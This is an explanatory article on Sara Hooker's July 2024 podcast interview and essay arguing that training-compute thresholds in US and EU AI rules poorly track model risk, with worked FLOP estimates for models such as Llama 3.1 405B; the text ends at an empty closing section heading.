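# Tim Scarfe's interview with Sara Hooker on compute thresholds in AI regulation

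## The July 2024 interview, its host and the laws it discussed

*Sara Hooker* (2024), an episode of the long-form machine learning podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), is an interview of about 66 minutes on how governments decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. It came out on 18 July 2024. Tim Scarfe, the show's host, interviewed Sara Hooker, who was then vice-president of research at the AI company Cohere and head of its research lab, Cohere For AI. They mainly discussed a rule that the United States and the European Union had both recently adopted, which places extra legal duties on developers who use more than a fixed amount of calculation to train a model. People in the field call the calculation "compute" and the fixed amount a "compute threshold".

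Hooker thinks compute thresholds are a poor way to find dangerous models. On 9 July, nine days before the interview, Cohere posted her essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In it, she argues that the amount of training compute is not a meaningful measure of a model's risk, and that a fixed threshold is not an effective response to that risk. She calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

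Hooker first appeared on Machine Learning Street Talk in the episode *Sara Hooker* (2020), when Scarfe, Yannic Kilcher and Sayak Paul interviewed her for two and a half hours. She worked at Google Brain then, and they discussed her paper on the hardware lottery, her term for how research ideas often win because they suit the chips and software of their day. She returned in 2022 for episode 92, which covered fairness, the interpretation of models' inner workings, and large language models. By 2024 she had founded and was leading Cohere For AI. Anja Kaspersen introduced it in the Carnegie Council's *Responsible AI & the Ethical Trade-offs of Large Models, with Sara Hooker* as a lab for fundamental research on hard machine-learning problems.

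MLST disclosed that the 2024 interview was the third video in its partnership with Cohere. In the show notes of *Sara Hooker* (2024), the hosts write, "We were not told what to say in the interview", and add that they cut nothing out. Their assurance doesn't cover how the partners chose the guest and the topic. Cohere builds language models, so it has a stake in how governments regulate them. Two of the models that Hooker praises in the essay for beating much larger rivals, Command R and Aya 23, are Cohere's. She did, however, send drafts to colleagues with differing views on thresholds, and she thanks them for their criticism.

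The episode's full title is "Why US AI Act Compute Thresholds Are Misguided", but there is no US AI Act. The title conflates an American executive order, which was an instruction from the president to federal agencies, with the European Union's AI Act, which is a statute. The episode's description correctly refers to policies in both places.

The word "misguided" also comes from the show, and it would be a stretch to read it as Scarfe's considered opinion. The description follows Hooker's thesis closely, as podcast descriptions tend to, and attributes no view on regulation or catastrophic risk to him. The same caution applies to his later episodes. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why a Nation Can't Outsource Its Frontier AI* (2026), Scarfe talked with Alistair Pullen, head of the company Cosine, about American export controls and a plan for a British language model, which Pullen argued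 for. Little in either episode's notes can be taken as Scarfe's own position on AI governance.

### The American order and the European Act

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump later revoked it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, by the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, calls the order the first real-world example of a compute threshold. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies building or planning to build "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models whose abilities attackers could also use (Federal Register, 2023).

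The companies had to report their training plans and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They had to disclose who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and how they guarded them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government had written its testing guidance, those results had to cover any tests the company had run on help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. The section did not require a licence or forbid any training run.

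The order used training compute to identify the models it covered. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Under the Federal Register text, both figures applied only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, which it then had to update regularly.

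The EU set its compute threshold ten times lower than the general American one. Under the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model belongs to the category "with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models, if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also decide to place a model in the category, whatever its compute, if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

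The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out how a developer can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the drafters expected developers to know in advance because large training runs take a lot of planning. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the developer. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. Section 4.2 of the American order had no such procedure, though it also required less of developers.

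Hooker's main complaint about both figures is that no policy document explained why the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 rather than something higher or lower. By her account, no model in use in mid-2024 met the general American threshold, and only a handful would meet the European one. She reads this as precautionary policy, based on a belief that future models will bring new dangers. By contrast, the protein model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded the biological threshold about sixfold, and Hooker saw no sign that it or its peers were more dangerous than their predecessors.

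The essay describes both thresholds as static and hard-coded. The numbers were indeed written into the legal texts, but the description is somewhat unfair because each text also gave officials the power, and in some circumstances the duty, to revise them. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when this is necessary to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Officials might still not use such powers in time, and Hooker doubted that constant revision would be good for a rule's credibility.

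### How to count the operations

A floating-point number is stored as a fixed number of digits scaled by an exponent, like 3.8 × 10^25 in scientific notation. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on such numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The Act, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The American order also counted operations on whole numbers.

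FLOP as a total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which is a speed. The American order used both. Besides the threshold for training, it set a reporting threshold for computing clusters (groups of linked machines in one data centre) at a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical peak, so a training run would take longer.

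Hooker grants that counting operations has advantages for a regulator. The count is the same whatever chips a developer uses, which matters because hardware differs so much between companies. A threshold based on the number of chips would soon be out of date, because each generation is faster than the last. Hooker also notes that a few cloud companies host most machine-learning work, so they could perhaps infer the number of operations themselves.

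There is also a simple way to estimate it from outside. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data in many languages, uses what it calls the standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens in the training text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token processed in training. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, so four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as comparing the tokens of a passage with one another.

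Llama 3.1 405B is a good case to try it on, because its developer published all the figures. Meta released the model on 23 July 2024, five days after the interview. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama Team put it at 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Then

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. (The paper elsewhere rounds the training text to "about 15T" tokens, which would give a slightly lower 3.6 × 10^25.) The model was therefore almost four times over the European line and at less than two-fifths of the American one. Meta judged its quality comparable to that of GPT-4, then one of the leading models. So one and the same model, close to the best available, fell below the American reporting line but was large enough for the European Act to presume a systemic risk, once the Act's rules took effect.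 In July 2024 they had not yet done so. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have had to train on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

Smaller models stay far below both compute thresholds, even with very long training. The table compares Llama with three other models. One is an example from the European Commission's guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The figures for the other two come from *UberWeb*.

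| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × N × D | Share of the EU line (10^25) | Share of the US line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Model A" in the Commission's guidelines | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | 0.75% | 0.075% |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion active, of 400 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17% | 1.7% |
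| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |

Trinity Large is a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. It uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters on any one token, and only those 13 billion belong in the formula. Using all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model above the European threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is a "dense" model, which uses every parameter on every token, so all of its parameters belong in the formula.

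The formula covers the main training run but nothing a developer does with the finished model, and some of Hooker's strongest objections are based on that omission.

### The conversation

After a two-minute introduction, Scarfe and Hooker spent about 24 minutes, more than a third of the episode, on Hooker's essay. The timings and order of topics come from the chapter list in the show notes, and the arguments below come from the essay.

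The essay opens by arguing that a government must estimate correctly where a danger comes from and then respond in proportion. Hooker illustrates failure at each step with a disaster. During the fourteenth-century plague, nobody had the medical knowledge to identify rats as carriers, so the estimate was wrong. Before the Great Fire of London in 1666, the authorities knew the danger from several earlier large fires but hesitated to act. Hooker thinks compute thresholds have both problems, because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a single fixed number to be the right tool.

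The references for the episode include "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argues that applying more compute to a problem has consistently worked better than trying to build human knowledge into a program. The essay is the best-known statement of the belief Hooker attacks, though she accepts a good part of it, writing that scale has been the least risky way to get a better model.

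At 26:42 the interview turned to the hardware lottery for under four minutes. Hooker's essay on the subject gives the example of graphics chips, which engineers developed for video games and animation. Researchers found only in the 2000s that these chips were also very good at the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later other researchers did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Hooker sees this as part of a larger history in which a change of tools can change how much a given amount of compute achieves. If that happened again, a threshold fitted to today's methods would be out of date.

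The next chapter, three minutes long, was about the "language gap": models trained mostly on English work poorly for speakers of other languages. The description of *Sara Hooker* calls this part "equally important", but the timings don't support this, even counting a later chapter of three and a half minutes on language and capabilities.

Scarfe and Hooker discussed safety for five minutes. The essay separates harms that models already cause, such as disinformation, bias and toxic text, from the help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control that some researchers fear from later models. Hooker does not dismiss the second group. But she argues that governments have few technical staff, and that a threshold covering almost no model now in use directs their attention to the future. She also objects that governments adopt such a threshold without telling the public which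 future danger they have in mind.

Scarfe and Hooker next discussed emergence for just under three minutes. In this field the word refers to abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow and that nobody predicted from smaller ones. Hooker takes such jumps as a sign that forecasting from compute is unreliable. A supporter of thresholds could instead argue that a danger that appears without warning is a reason to examine every unusually large model closely.

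Scarfe and Hooker then spent about four minutes in total on creativity, the "long tail" (the rare cases in a model's training data) and the effect of language models on society, followed by three minutes on bias in models. The episode's references also list ARC, a set of puzzles by François Chollet that tests reasoning on unfamiliar problems, and a paper on finding interpretable features inside Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet.

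The last chapter, "Ethical frameworks and RLHF", lasted roughly 13 minutes and was the longest after the one on the essay. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Hooker is a co-author of three papers on this kind of training in the episode's references: one on a simpler algorithm for it, one on using it in many languages, and one on reducing harm when standards of what is harmful differ between places and languages. The subject also bears on the laws, because two models can have the same training compute while only one of them has had safety training of this kind. Hooker points out that the two would count as equally risky under a threshold.

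## Hooker's evidence that more compute does not reliably mean more capability or risk

The case for a compute threshold is that more training compute makes a model more capable, and that more capability makes it more dangerous. Hooker devotes the scientific half of her essay to the first claim. She mostly takes the second for granted, writing that small models are "rapidly becoming more performant and riskier", and she doesn't compare how much small and large models help with weapons or cyberattacks.

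### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually work best, "by a large margin". Most researchers, he wrote, have worked as if the available computation were fixed, which leaves human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

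Hooker says one reason scaling is popular is that it fits the way companies plan from quarter to quarter. She objects that Sutton's bitter lesson can't explain why some small models beat much bigger ones. Sutton could fairly reply that he never ruled this out, since his rule compares kinds of method over decades. The small models in Hooker's examples are also general learning systems that developers trained with enormous amounts of compute. Her examples are evidence against the cruder belief that the bigger of two models is the better one, and compute thresholds are closer to that belief than Sutton's rule is.

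Hooker's hardware-lottery thesis of 2020 poses a deeper problem for Sutton. She argues that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, and that a good idea can look like a failure for years because no machine runs it well. Neural networks are her main example. Once graphics chips allowed researchers to train deeper networks, results on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, jumped in 2011, 2012 and 2015. The general methods Sutton cites may therefore have won partly because the hardware of the day could speed them up. Hooker also warned that chips were becoming more specialised, which makes it more expensive to try ideas that don't fit them. In the 2024 essay she doubts that any pre-2012 forecast of what compute would achieve still held once deep networks arrived.

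### Three things that change what compute buys

The first is better data. Developers can remove duplicates from the training text, throw out poor passages and favour useful ones. In the formula 6 × N × D, halving the number of tokens D halves the compute. In slides for a 2025 lecture, Hooker, in *The changing space of optimization*, describes an experiment in which her team trained on as little as 30% of the original dataset and still beat a model trained on all of it. (The compute falls by the same proportion only if the model doesn't read the smaller set more often.)

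Second, Hooker argues that better methods for training and using models have contributed as much to recent progress as compute has, while adding few or no training operations. After a model's initial training, developers now train it further on examples of instructions and good answers, or on people's preferences between answers. They also let models reason step by step, look up documents and use tools, and they train small models on the outputs of stronger ones.

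Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured a related kind of progress in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a run of 10^25 operations two years later with about 1.25 × 10^24. But their 90% confidence interval is wide, from 2 to 22 months, so the reduction over two years could be anywhere from about twofold to about four-thousandfold. They measured only improvements in pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, not the later techniques on Hooker's list. They also found that growth in compute contributed even more to progress over the period than better algorithms did, which doesn't quite fit her "as much".

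Her third reason is architecture, the basic design of the network. She argues that today's networks are wasteful by design. Training normally shows the model every example equally often and minimises its average error, so a rare pattern contributes little to the training signal and takes a long time to learn. Each update also changes the whole network, so new information can overwrite old. A design without these faults could make an existing threshold irrelevant, but nobody can say when one will arrive. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the news site Transformer, describes bets on several alternatives but notes that the transformer architecture has dominated AI for a decade.

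### Size and rare examples

Hooker's view of what a network gains from size comes from experiments in shrinking networks. She and her colleagues trained an image classifier, deleted many of its weights and compared the smaller version with the original on individual pictures. Hooker reports in the slides that ResNet-50, a widely used image network, loses only about 3% of its performance with 90% of its weights removed.

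*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) found that compressing models hardly changed their overall accuracy but caused disproportionately high errors on a small set of examples. Pruning, which deletes weights, did the most harm to features that were underrepresented in the data. Hooker concludes that most of a network's weights are used for a small fraction of its training data, and that learning unusual cases through scaling takes a great deal of compute.

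The researchers deleted the weights after training, when they had already used the compute for the full network, so it doesn't follow that a developer could have avoided using that compute.

Rare cases also matter for safety. Detailed instructions for growing a pathogen, for example, would make up a tiny share of any training text. If larger models mainly gain by learning rare material, size could matter more for that kind of danger than average scores suggest. This inference is weak because it rests on experiments with images, but it goes against Hooker's conclusion. Hooker notes that larger models memorise more rare items, which makes them more likely to leak private data, and that they tend to produce more toxic text. But she argues that both effects appear far below 10^25 operations.

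### The leaderboard, and a check on compute

Hooker's main evidence on language models comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models by their average score on a set of tests. For each day, she took the best score among submitted models of up to 13 billion parameters. In about two years, that score rose from an average of 38.59% to an average of 77.15% across the 2024 submissions. She then plotted every larger model that scored below the best small one and found that their number grew over time.

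The first result is striking, though some of the rise may come from models that had seen the public test questions in training. The second is weaker than it looks. Anyone could submit a model, so the number of large models scoring below the best small one would grow as submissions increased and as the best small score rose. The plot also leaves out the large models that did better than the small ones. In her 2025 slides, Hooker concedes that on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models, "it is very clear the largest models index higher". The highest-ranked model there with a known parameter count was DeepSeek-R1, at 685 billion.

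A more basic difficulty is that Hooker sorts the models by parameters, whereas the laws set their thresholds in operations. She writes in her essay that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, as Cohere's Aya 23 8B does BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She gives no token counts. Applying the previous section's estimate to the counts that the developers published gives the following results.

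| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × N × D | Share of the EU line (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.366 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4% |

Llama-3 8B beat Falcon with roughly a fifth of the compute, so that example still supports Hooker's claim. BLOOM has 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but its developers used only about half as much compute because they trained it on so little text. Training any 8-billion-parameter model on more than about 8 trillion tokens takes more compute than training BLOOM did. Aya's win over BLOOM therefore shows that a small model can beat a bigger one, but it may not show that a model can win with less compute.

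The same doubt applies to the leaderboard. As the newsletter AI Snake Oil observed, models were getting smaller while developers trained them for longer. Extra compute may therefore explain part of the rise among small models, and Hooker's plots can't separate its effect from that of better methods. All three models in the table also fall below the European threshold of 10^25, so they provide evidence about compute in general but little about what happens above that level.

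### Forecasting abilities from compute

To choose a threshold on scientific grounds, a lawmaker would need to know which abilities appear at which amount of compute. The usual forecasting tool is a scaling law, which in its simplest form is

error ≈ a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, and researchers find a and b by fitting the curve to models they have already trained. The error measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would multiply the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A regulator cannot tell from the formula whether a model with 11% less error can write working malware.

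In her central argument on prediction, Hooker writes that researchers have shown scaling laws to hold for next-word error, but that the results on real tasks are often "murky or inconsistent". Some abilities improve along irregular curves, and others seem to appear suddenly. The fits often rest on fewer than 100 data points, because each point requires training a whole model, which is expensive. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing some fits even for next-word error. She grants that a scaling law can help a developer choose how much data to use in its next run, but a lawmaker has to look several orders of magnitude further ahead, where small errors in the fit grow large.

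Researchers dispute how much of the suddenness is real. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, whose work Hooker cites, argued in 2023 that many jumps come from how researchers score a test, because a score can rise sharply while the underlying skill improves gradually. For example, a test might consist of 20-step problems that earn a point only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would solve about 1% of them. At 90% per step it would solve 12%, and at 99% it would solve 82%.

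Forecasters might therefore do better by tracking the success rate per step instead of the final score, but they would still have to know which steps matter and how many a dangerous task involves. Regulators care about the whole task, since an attacker who fails at step 19 does not complete it.

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make a similar criticism of the idea that abilities emerge with scale. They separate two claims that people often conflate. The weak claim is that error falls as a power law of compute, and the strong claim is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. They argue that experiments could refute only the weak claim, because the strong one doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. A compute threshold based on the strong claim would have the same defect.

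Hooker also reports a counterexample to her argument. The ability to write computer code has followed a fairly predictable power law across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Coding skill bears directly on cyberattacks, one of the dangers named in the American order, so forecasting that danger from compute might work reasonably well. She treats this as another reason for governments to specify which dangers they fear, since some are much easier to predict than others.

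### "Slow death" and a company built on it

In late 2025 Hooker widened the argument in a new essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. The essay says more about where progress will come from instead: compute used when a model answers, synthetic data that developers can shape to their needs, and better interfaces between people and models. Hooker also blames the faith in scaling for changes in research culture, including the concentration of breakthroughs in wealthy regions and industry labs' decision to stop publishing. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) quotes a passage in which she welcomes the less reliable gains from compute because they make computer science "interesting again".

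The evidence about models is largely the same as in 2024. Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM. All four models were old by late 2025, and a claim that scaling is dying needed evidence from the newest and largest training runs. Dubach, who follows AI spending as an investor, thought Hooker was either early to a great insight or "about to be very publicly wrong".

By then Hooker had a financial stake in whether more compute reliably means more capability. She had left Cohere and founded Adaption Labs with Sudip Roy, Cohere's former senior director of inference, according to BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*. *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 4 February 2026) reported the company's first funding round, led by Emergence Capital Partners. Adaption wants to build models that learn continuously and cost less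 to run. One of its methods keeps the main model's weights fixed and picks a small add-on model to suit each question.

Adaption's investors describe the company in the terms of Hooker's research. Emergence Capital writes in *Adaptable AI for an Adapting World* that the founders firmly believe "scale alone is no longer enough", and Mozilla Ventures calls Adaption a "bet against brute-force AI" in the subtitle of *Everything Intelligent Adapts*. Hooker held these views long before she founded the company, so the money doesn't explain them, but it does give her a reason to keep holding them. Companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres have a larger incentive to believe the opposite.

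### What frontier developers did in 2025 and 2026

The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than those of mid-2024, but it is harder to tell how much of that progress came from compute, and from which kind.

Hooker told Kahn that she expects few labs to make their models four times bigger every year, mainly because of "saturation in the architecture". She may be right about model size, but computing power has grown nearly that fast. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that the raw compute of a frontier training system increases about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55 times a year. The estimate includes a site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026.

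Developers didn't put all of this into bigger pre-training runs. The news site Transformer describes a trade-off between pre-training, later training and running the finished models for customers, and finds that companies gave pre-training lower priority in the year before GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 with less pre-training than its predecessor. According to Transformer, companies didn't have enough compute to do everything at once, or enough of it in one place, and were under pressure to release something better quickly.

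Hooker's saturation and Transformer's shortage both fit a year of modest pre-training. If the architecture is saturated, a much larger run will disappoint, but if hardware was the bottleneck, the run should improve capability once the machines are available. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, expected the next step from Google and Anthropic in late 2026 to early 2027. It argued that until then, most of the chips available for running models couldn't efficiently serve one as large as the new training compute called for. That would be a small hardware lottery, because the machines for running models would limit what developers choose to train.

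Google's Gemini 3 is an early piece of evidence, though the source is weak. In *The Scaling Wall Was A Mirage*, a blog post that relies on a tweet about the model, the investor Tunguz says Gemini 3 has one trillion parameters, the same as Gemini 2.5. Yet it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 19 of 20 benchmarks. Tunguz takes this as proof that pre-training had not hit a wall. If his figure is right, it also supports Hooker's narrower point that a model can improve a great deal without growing. But an unchanged parameter count doesn't show how much compute Google used.

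Much of the new spending went to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, often in mathematics or coding, and a program rewards the successful ones. This is also training compute, but it has a different effect from a larger pre-training run. It improves how a model works through problems, often by teaching it to reason at greater length, which makes each use of the model more expensive.

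Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* discusses a chart that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On problems from a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more compute, whether it was used in training or in answering. But the chart's compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step up in accuracy required several times as much compute as the one before. The essay accepts that scaling "has clearly worked" but objects to how much compute it takes. Hooker makes much the same objection in her slides, where she tells listeners who doubt that transformers are saturated that the current path is still "extremely expensive". That claim has held up better than the one in the title of her 2025 essay.

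Hooker pressed the point about cost at a June 2026 conference, which Goldman (2026) covered for Fortune in *Why are AI bills exploding?* She said that perhaps 90% of problems are very easy and that nobody should be "throwing a massive model" at them. Rodrigo Liang, head of the chip company SambaNova, replied that scale still matters for now and that the biggest models aren't going away soon. Both can be right, because a regulator would look for danger outside the easy tasks.

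People who train models tend to describe the relationship less starkly than either camp. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) is a practitioner's note based partly on "vibes", by its own account. Beren calls it "obviously true at some level" that a bigger model with more compute gets better, but says that improving a model this way isn't as easy as people assume. Falcon 180B's developers, for example, used five times the compute used to train Llama-3 8B and got a weaker model.

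## What a count of operations leaves out, and what Hooker would use instead

Even a lawmaker who trusts training compute as a guide to capability has to decide which operations to count. In July 2024 neither the American order nor the European Act gave developers much guidance on this, and Hooker warned that such a loosely defined number would be easy to manipulate. The European Commission has since filled in many of the details in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, exactly a year after the interview. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

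Their general rule is that a developer should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The table shows how the rule applies.

| Compute used for | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| The developer's own pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Writing synthetic training text that stays private, including text the developer throws away | Yes |
| Writing synthetic text that anyone can access | No |
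| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during training | No |
| Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

### Compute used after training

The biggest gap on Hooker's list is inference-time compute, the computation a finished model uses to produce answers. A model can reason at length before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best, and neither adds to its training compute. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. The user still has to recognise the right answer, but that is easy for some tasks, such as breaking into a computer, where it's clear whether an attempt worked.

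Hooker cites a 2023 estimate by Tom Davidson and colleagues that techniques of this kind improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times would. By that estimate, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the European threshold, could perform like one trained with 10^25 to 4 × 10^25.

Users can also add knowledge after training. In 2024, Google's Gemini could take in two million tokens at once, enough for several books. Hooker points out that someone could give a model sensitive biological data this way, and the FLOP count would then be a poor measure of what it can do.

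The Commission's rules close a small part of this gap. When a model learns by reinforcement from its own attempts at problems, the compute used for those attempts should count toward the threshold, because they contribute to the model's capabilities. The compute used to answer customers doesn't count, and it would be hard to include because a developer can't know during training how long customers will later let the model run. If that later use makes a model dangerous, the EU has to rely on the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold.

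### Distilled and borrowed models

In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a company has a model with 400 billion parameters write a trillion tokens of private training text. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the text costs

2 × (400 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

Training a student with 8 billion parameters on that text takes another 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12, or about 4.8 × 10^22, operations. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate the text, which makes the student's total almost 18 times as large. That total is still only 8.5% of the threshold, and it doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. If the company published the text, it could also leave out the compute used to generate it.

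Hooker also worries about models that pass from one developer to another. Companies often release a model between stages of training, and the most downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face are base models, which suit further training. Under the guidelines, a second company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.19 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, but the first company stayed under the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute. If the first company had done all the training, the full amount would have counted.

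Most modifications use far less than a third of the original model's training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of pre-training compute. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet its test. Its *General FAQ* describes this as deliberate, so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy duties.

### Models with many parts, and cheaper arithmetic

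Hooker asks how to count mixture-of-experts models, and recommends including the compute for every expert. The guidelines don't mention the design by name, but their method, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, still applies. Different tokens go to different experts, so the 1.3 × 10^24 operations of Trinity Large already include the training of all of them. The design's efficiency is a harder problem. An equally capable dense model might need many more operations, so a strong mixture-of-experts model can stay further below the threshold.

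Products often combine several models. In a cascade, the output of one model becomes the input of the next. Three models trained with 8 × 10^24 operations each are all below the 10^25 threshold, but their sum is 2.4 × 10^25. A regulator may miss a capable system if it counts the models separately, or catch a harmless product made of many modest models if it adds them up. The Commission adds up the training compute when a developer merges several models' weights into one, but has no such rule for models that stay separate and work together. Hooker has the same concern about agents, whose abilities depend heavily on the tools and other agents they can use.

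A count of operations also leaves out the precision of the arithmetic. Developers increasingly store numbers with fewer digits to save memory, and some use whole numbers instead of floating-point ones. The American order counted both kinds of operation equally. Hooker objects that a low-precision operation usually achieves less, so equal counting overstates the risk of a model that relies on them. She makes the opposite complaint about the EU, whose definition covers only floating-point operations and might miss a model trained on whole numbers. Under the EU guidelines, all operations now count equally "independently of floating-point precision". This settles how to count operations on floating-point numbers of different lengths, but the guidelines don't mention whole numbers.

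Hooker also asks whether developers should report the operations their hardware could theoretically perform or those it actually performed. The Commission lets them work from the model's design or from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

One of its examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours, or 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds, to train on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At half that speed, the total is about 6.6 × 10^23 operations. Estimates may be off by 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations for a run that took 1.04 × 10^25. This matters only for models close to the threshold.

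### The biological threshold

The American order's lower threshold for biology is Hooker's best case, because it seems to have gone wrong in both directions. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that xTrimoPGLM exceeded the threshold of 10^23 operations by a factor of six. Hooker saw no rise in risk, which suggests that the threshold was too low. Many other models were within a factor of ten of it. But Hooker gives no test results on their risk, and the order's reporting requirement was one way for the government to obtain some.

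The opposite error arose because the order applied this line only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, which Hooker takes to mean at least half of the training data. A developer planning a run as large as xTrimoPGLM's could therefore escape the rule by mixing in slightly more ordinary text than biological data. The model would train on the same biological data, but the run would double to about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The general threshold of 10^26 would now apply, and the run would reach only 1.2% of it.

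Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b fit this description. Both can work with biological sequences, but neither was trained primarily on them, so Hooker expects that neither would have counted as biological. Galactica's makers released it in 2022, the year before Biden signed the order, so they weren't trying to evade it. The boundary has become no clearer since. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* classifies about 13% of the models in the database as general-purpose, a group that includes both frontier language models and broad biological ones.

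The EU has no separate compute threshold for biological models. Under the Commission's main test, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or make images or video from text. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* objects that this test leaves out biological models, including some that exceed the compute threshold. The Commission allows exceptions for models that show unusual generality, but a model that only designs proteins would probably stay outside the rules, even if those proteins were very dangerous.

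### Safety training and the language gap

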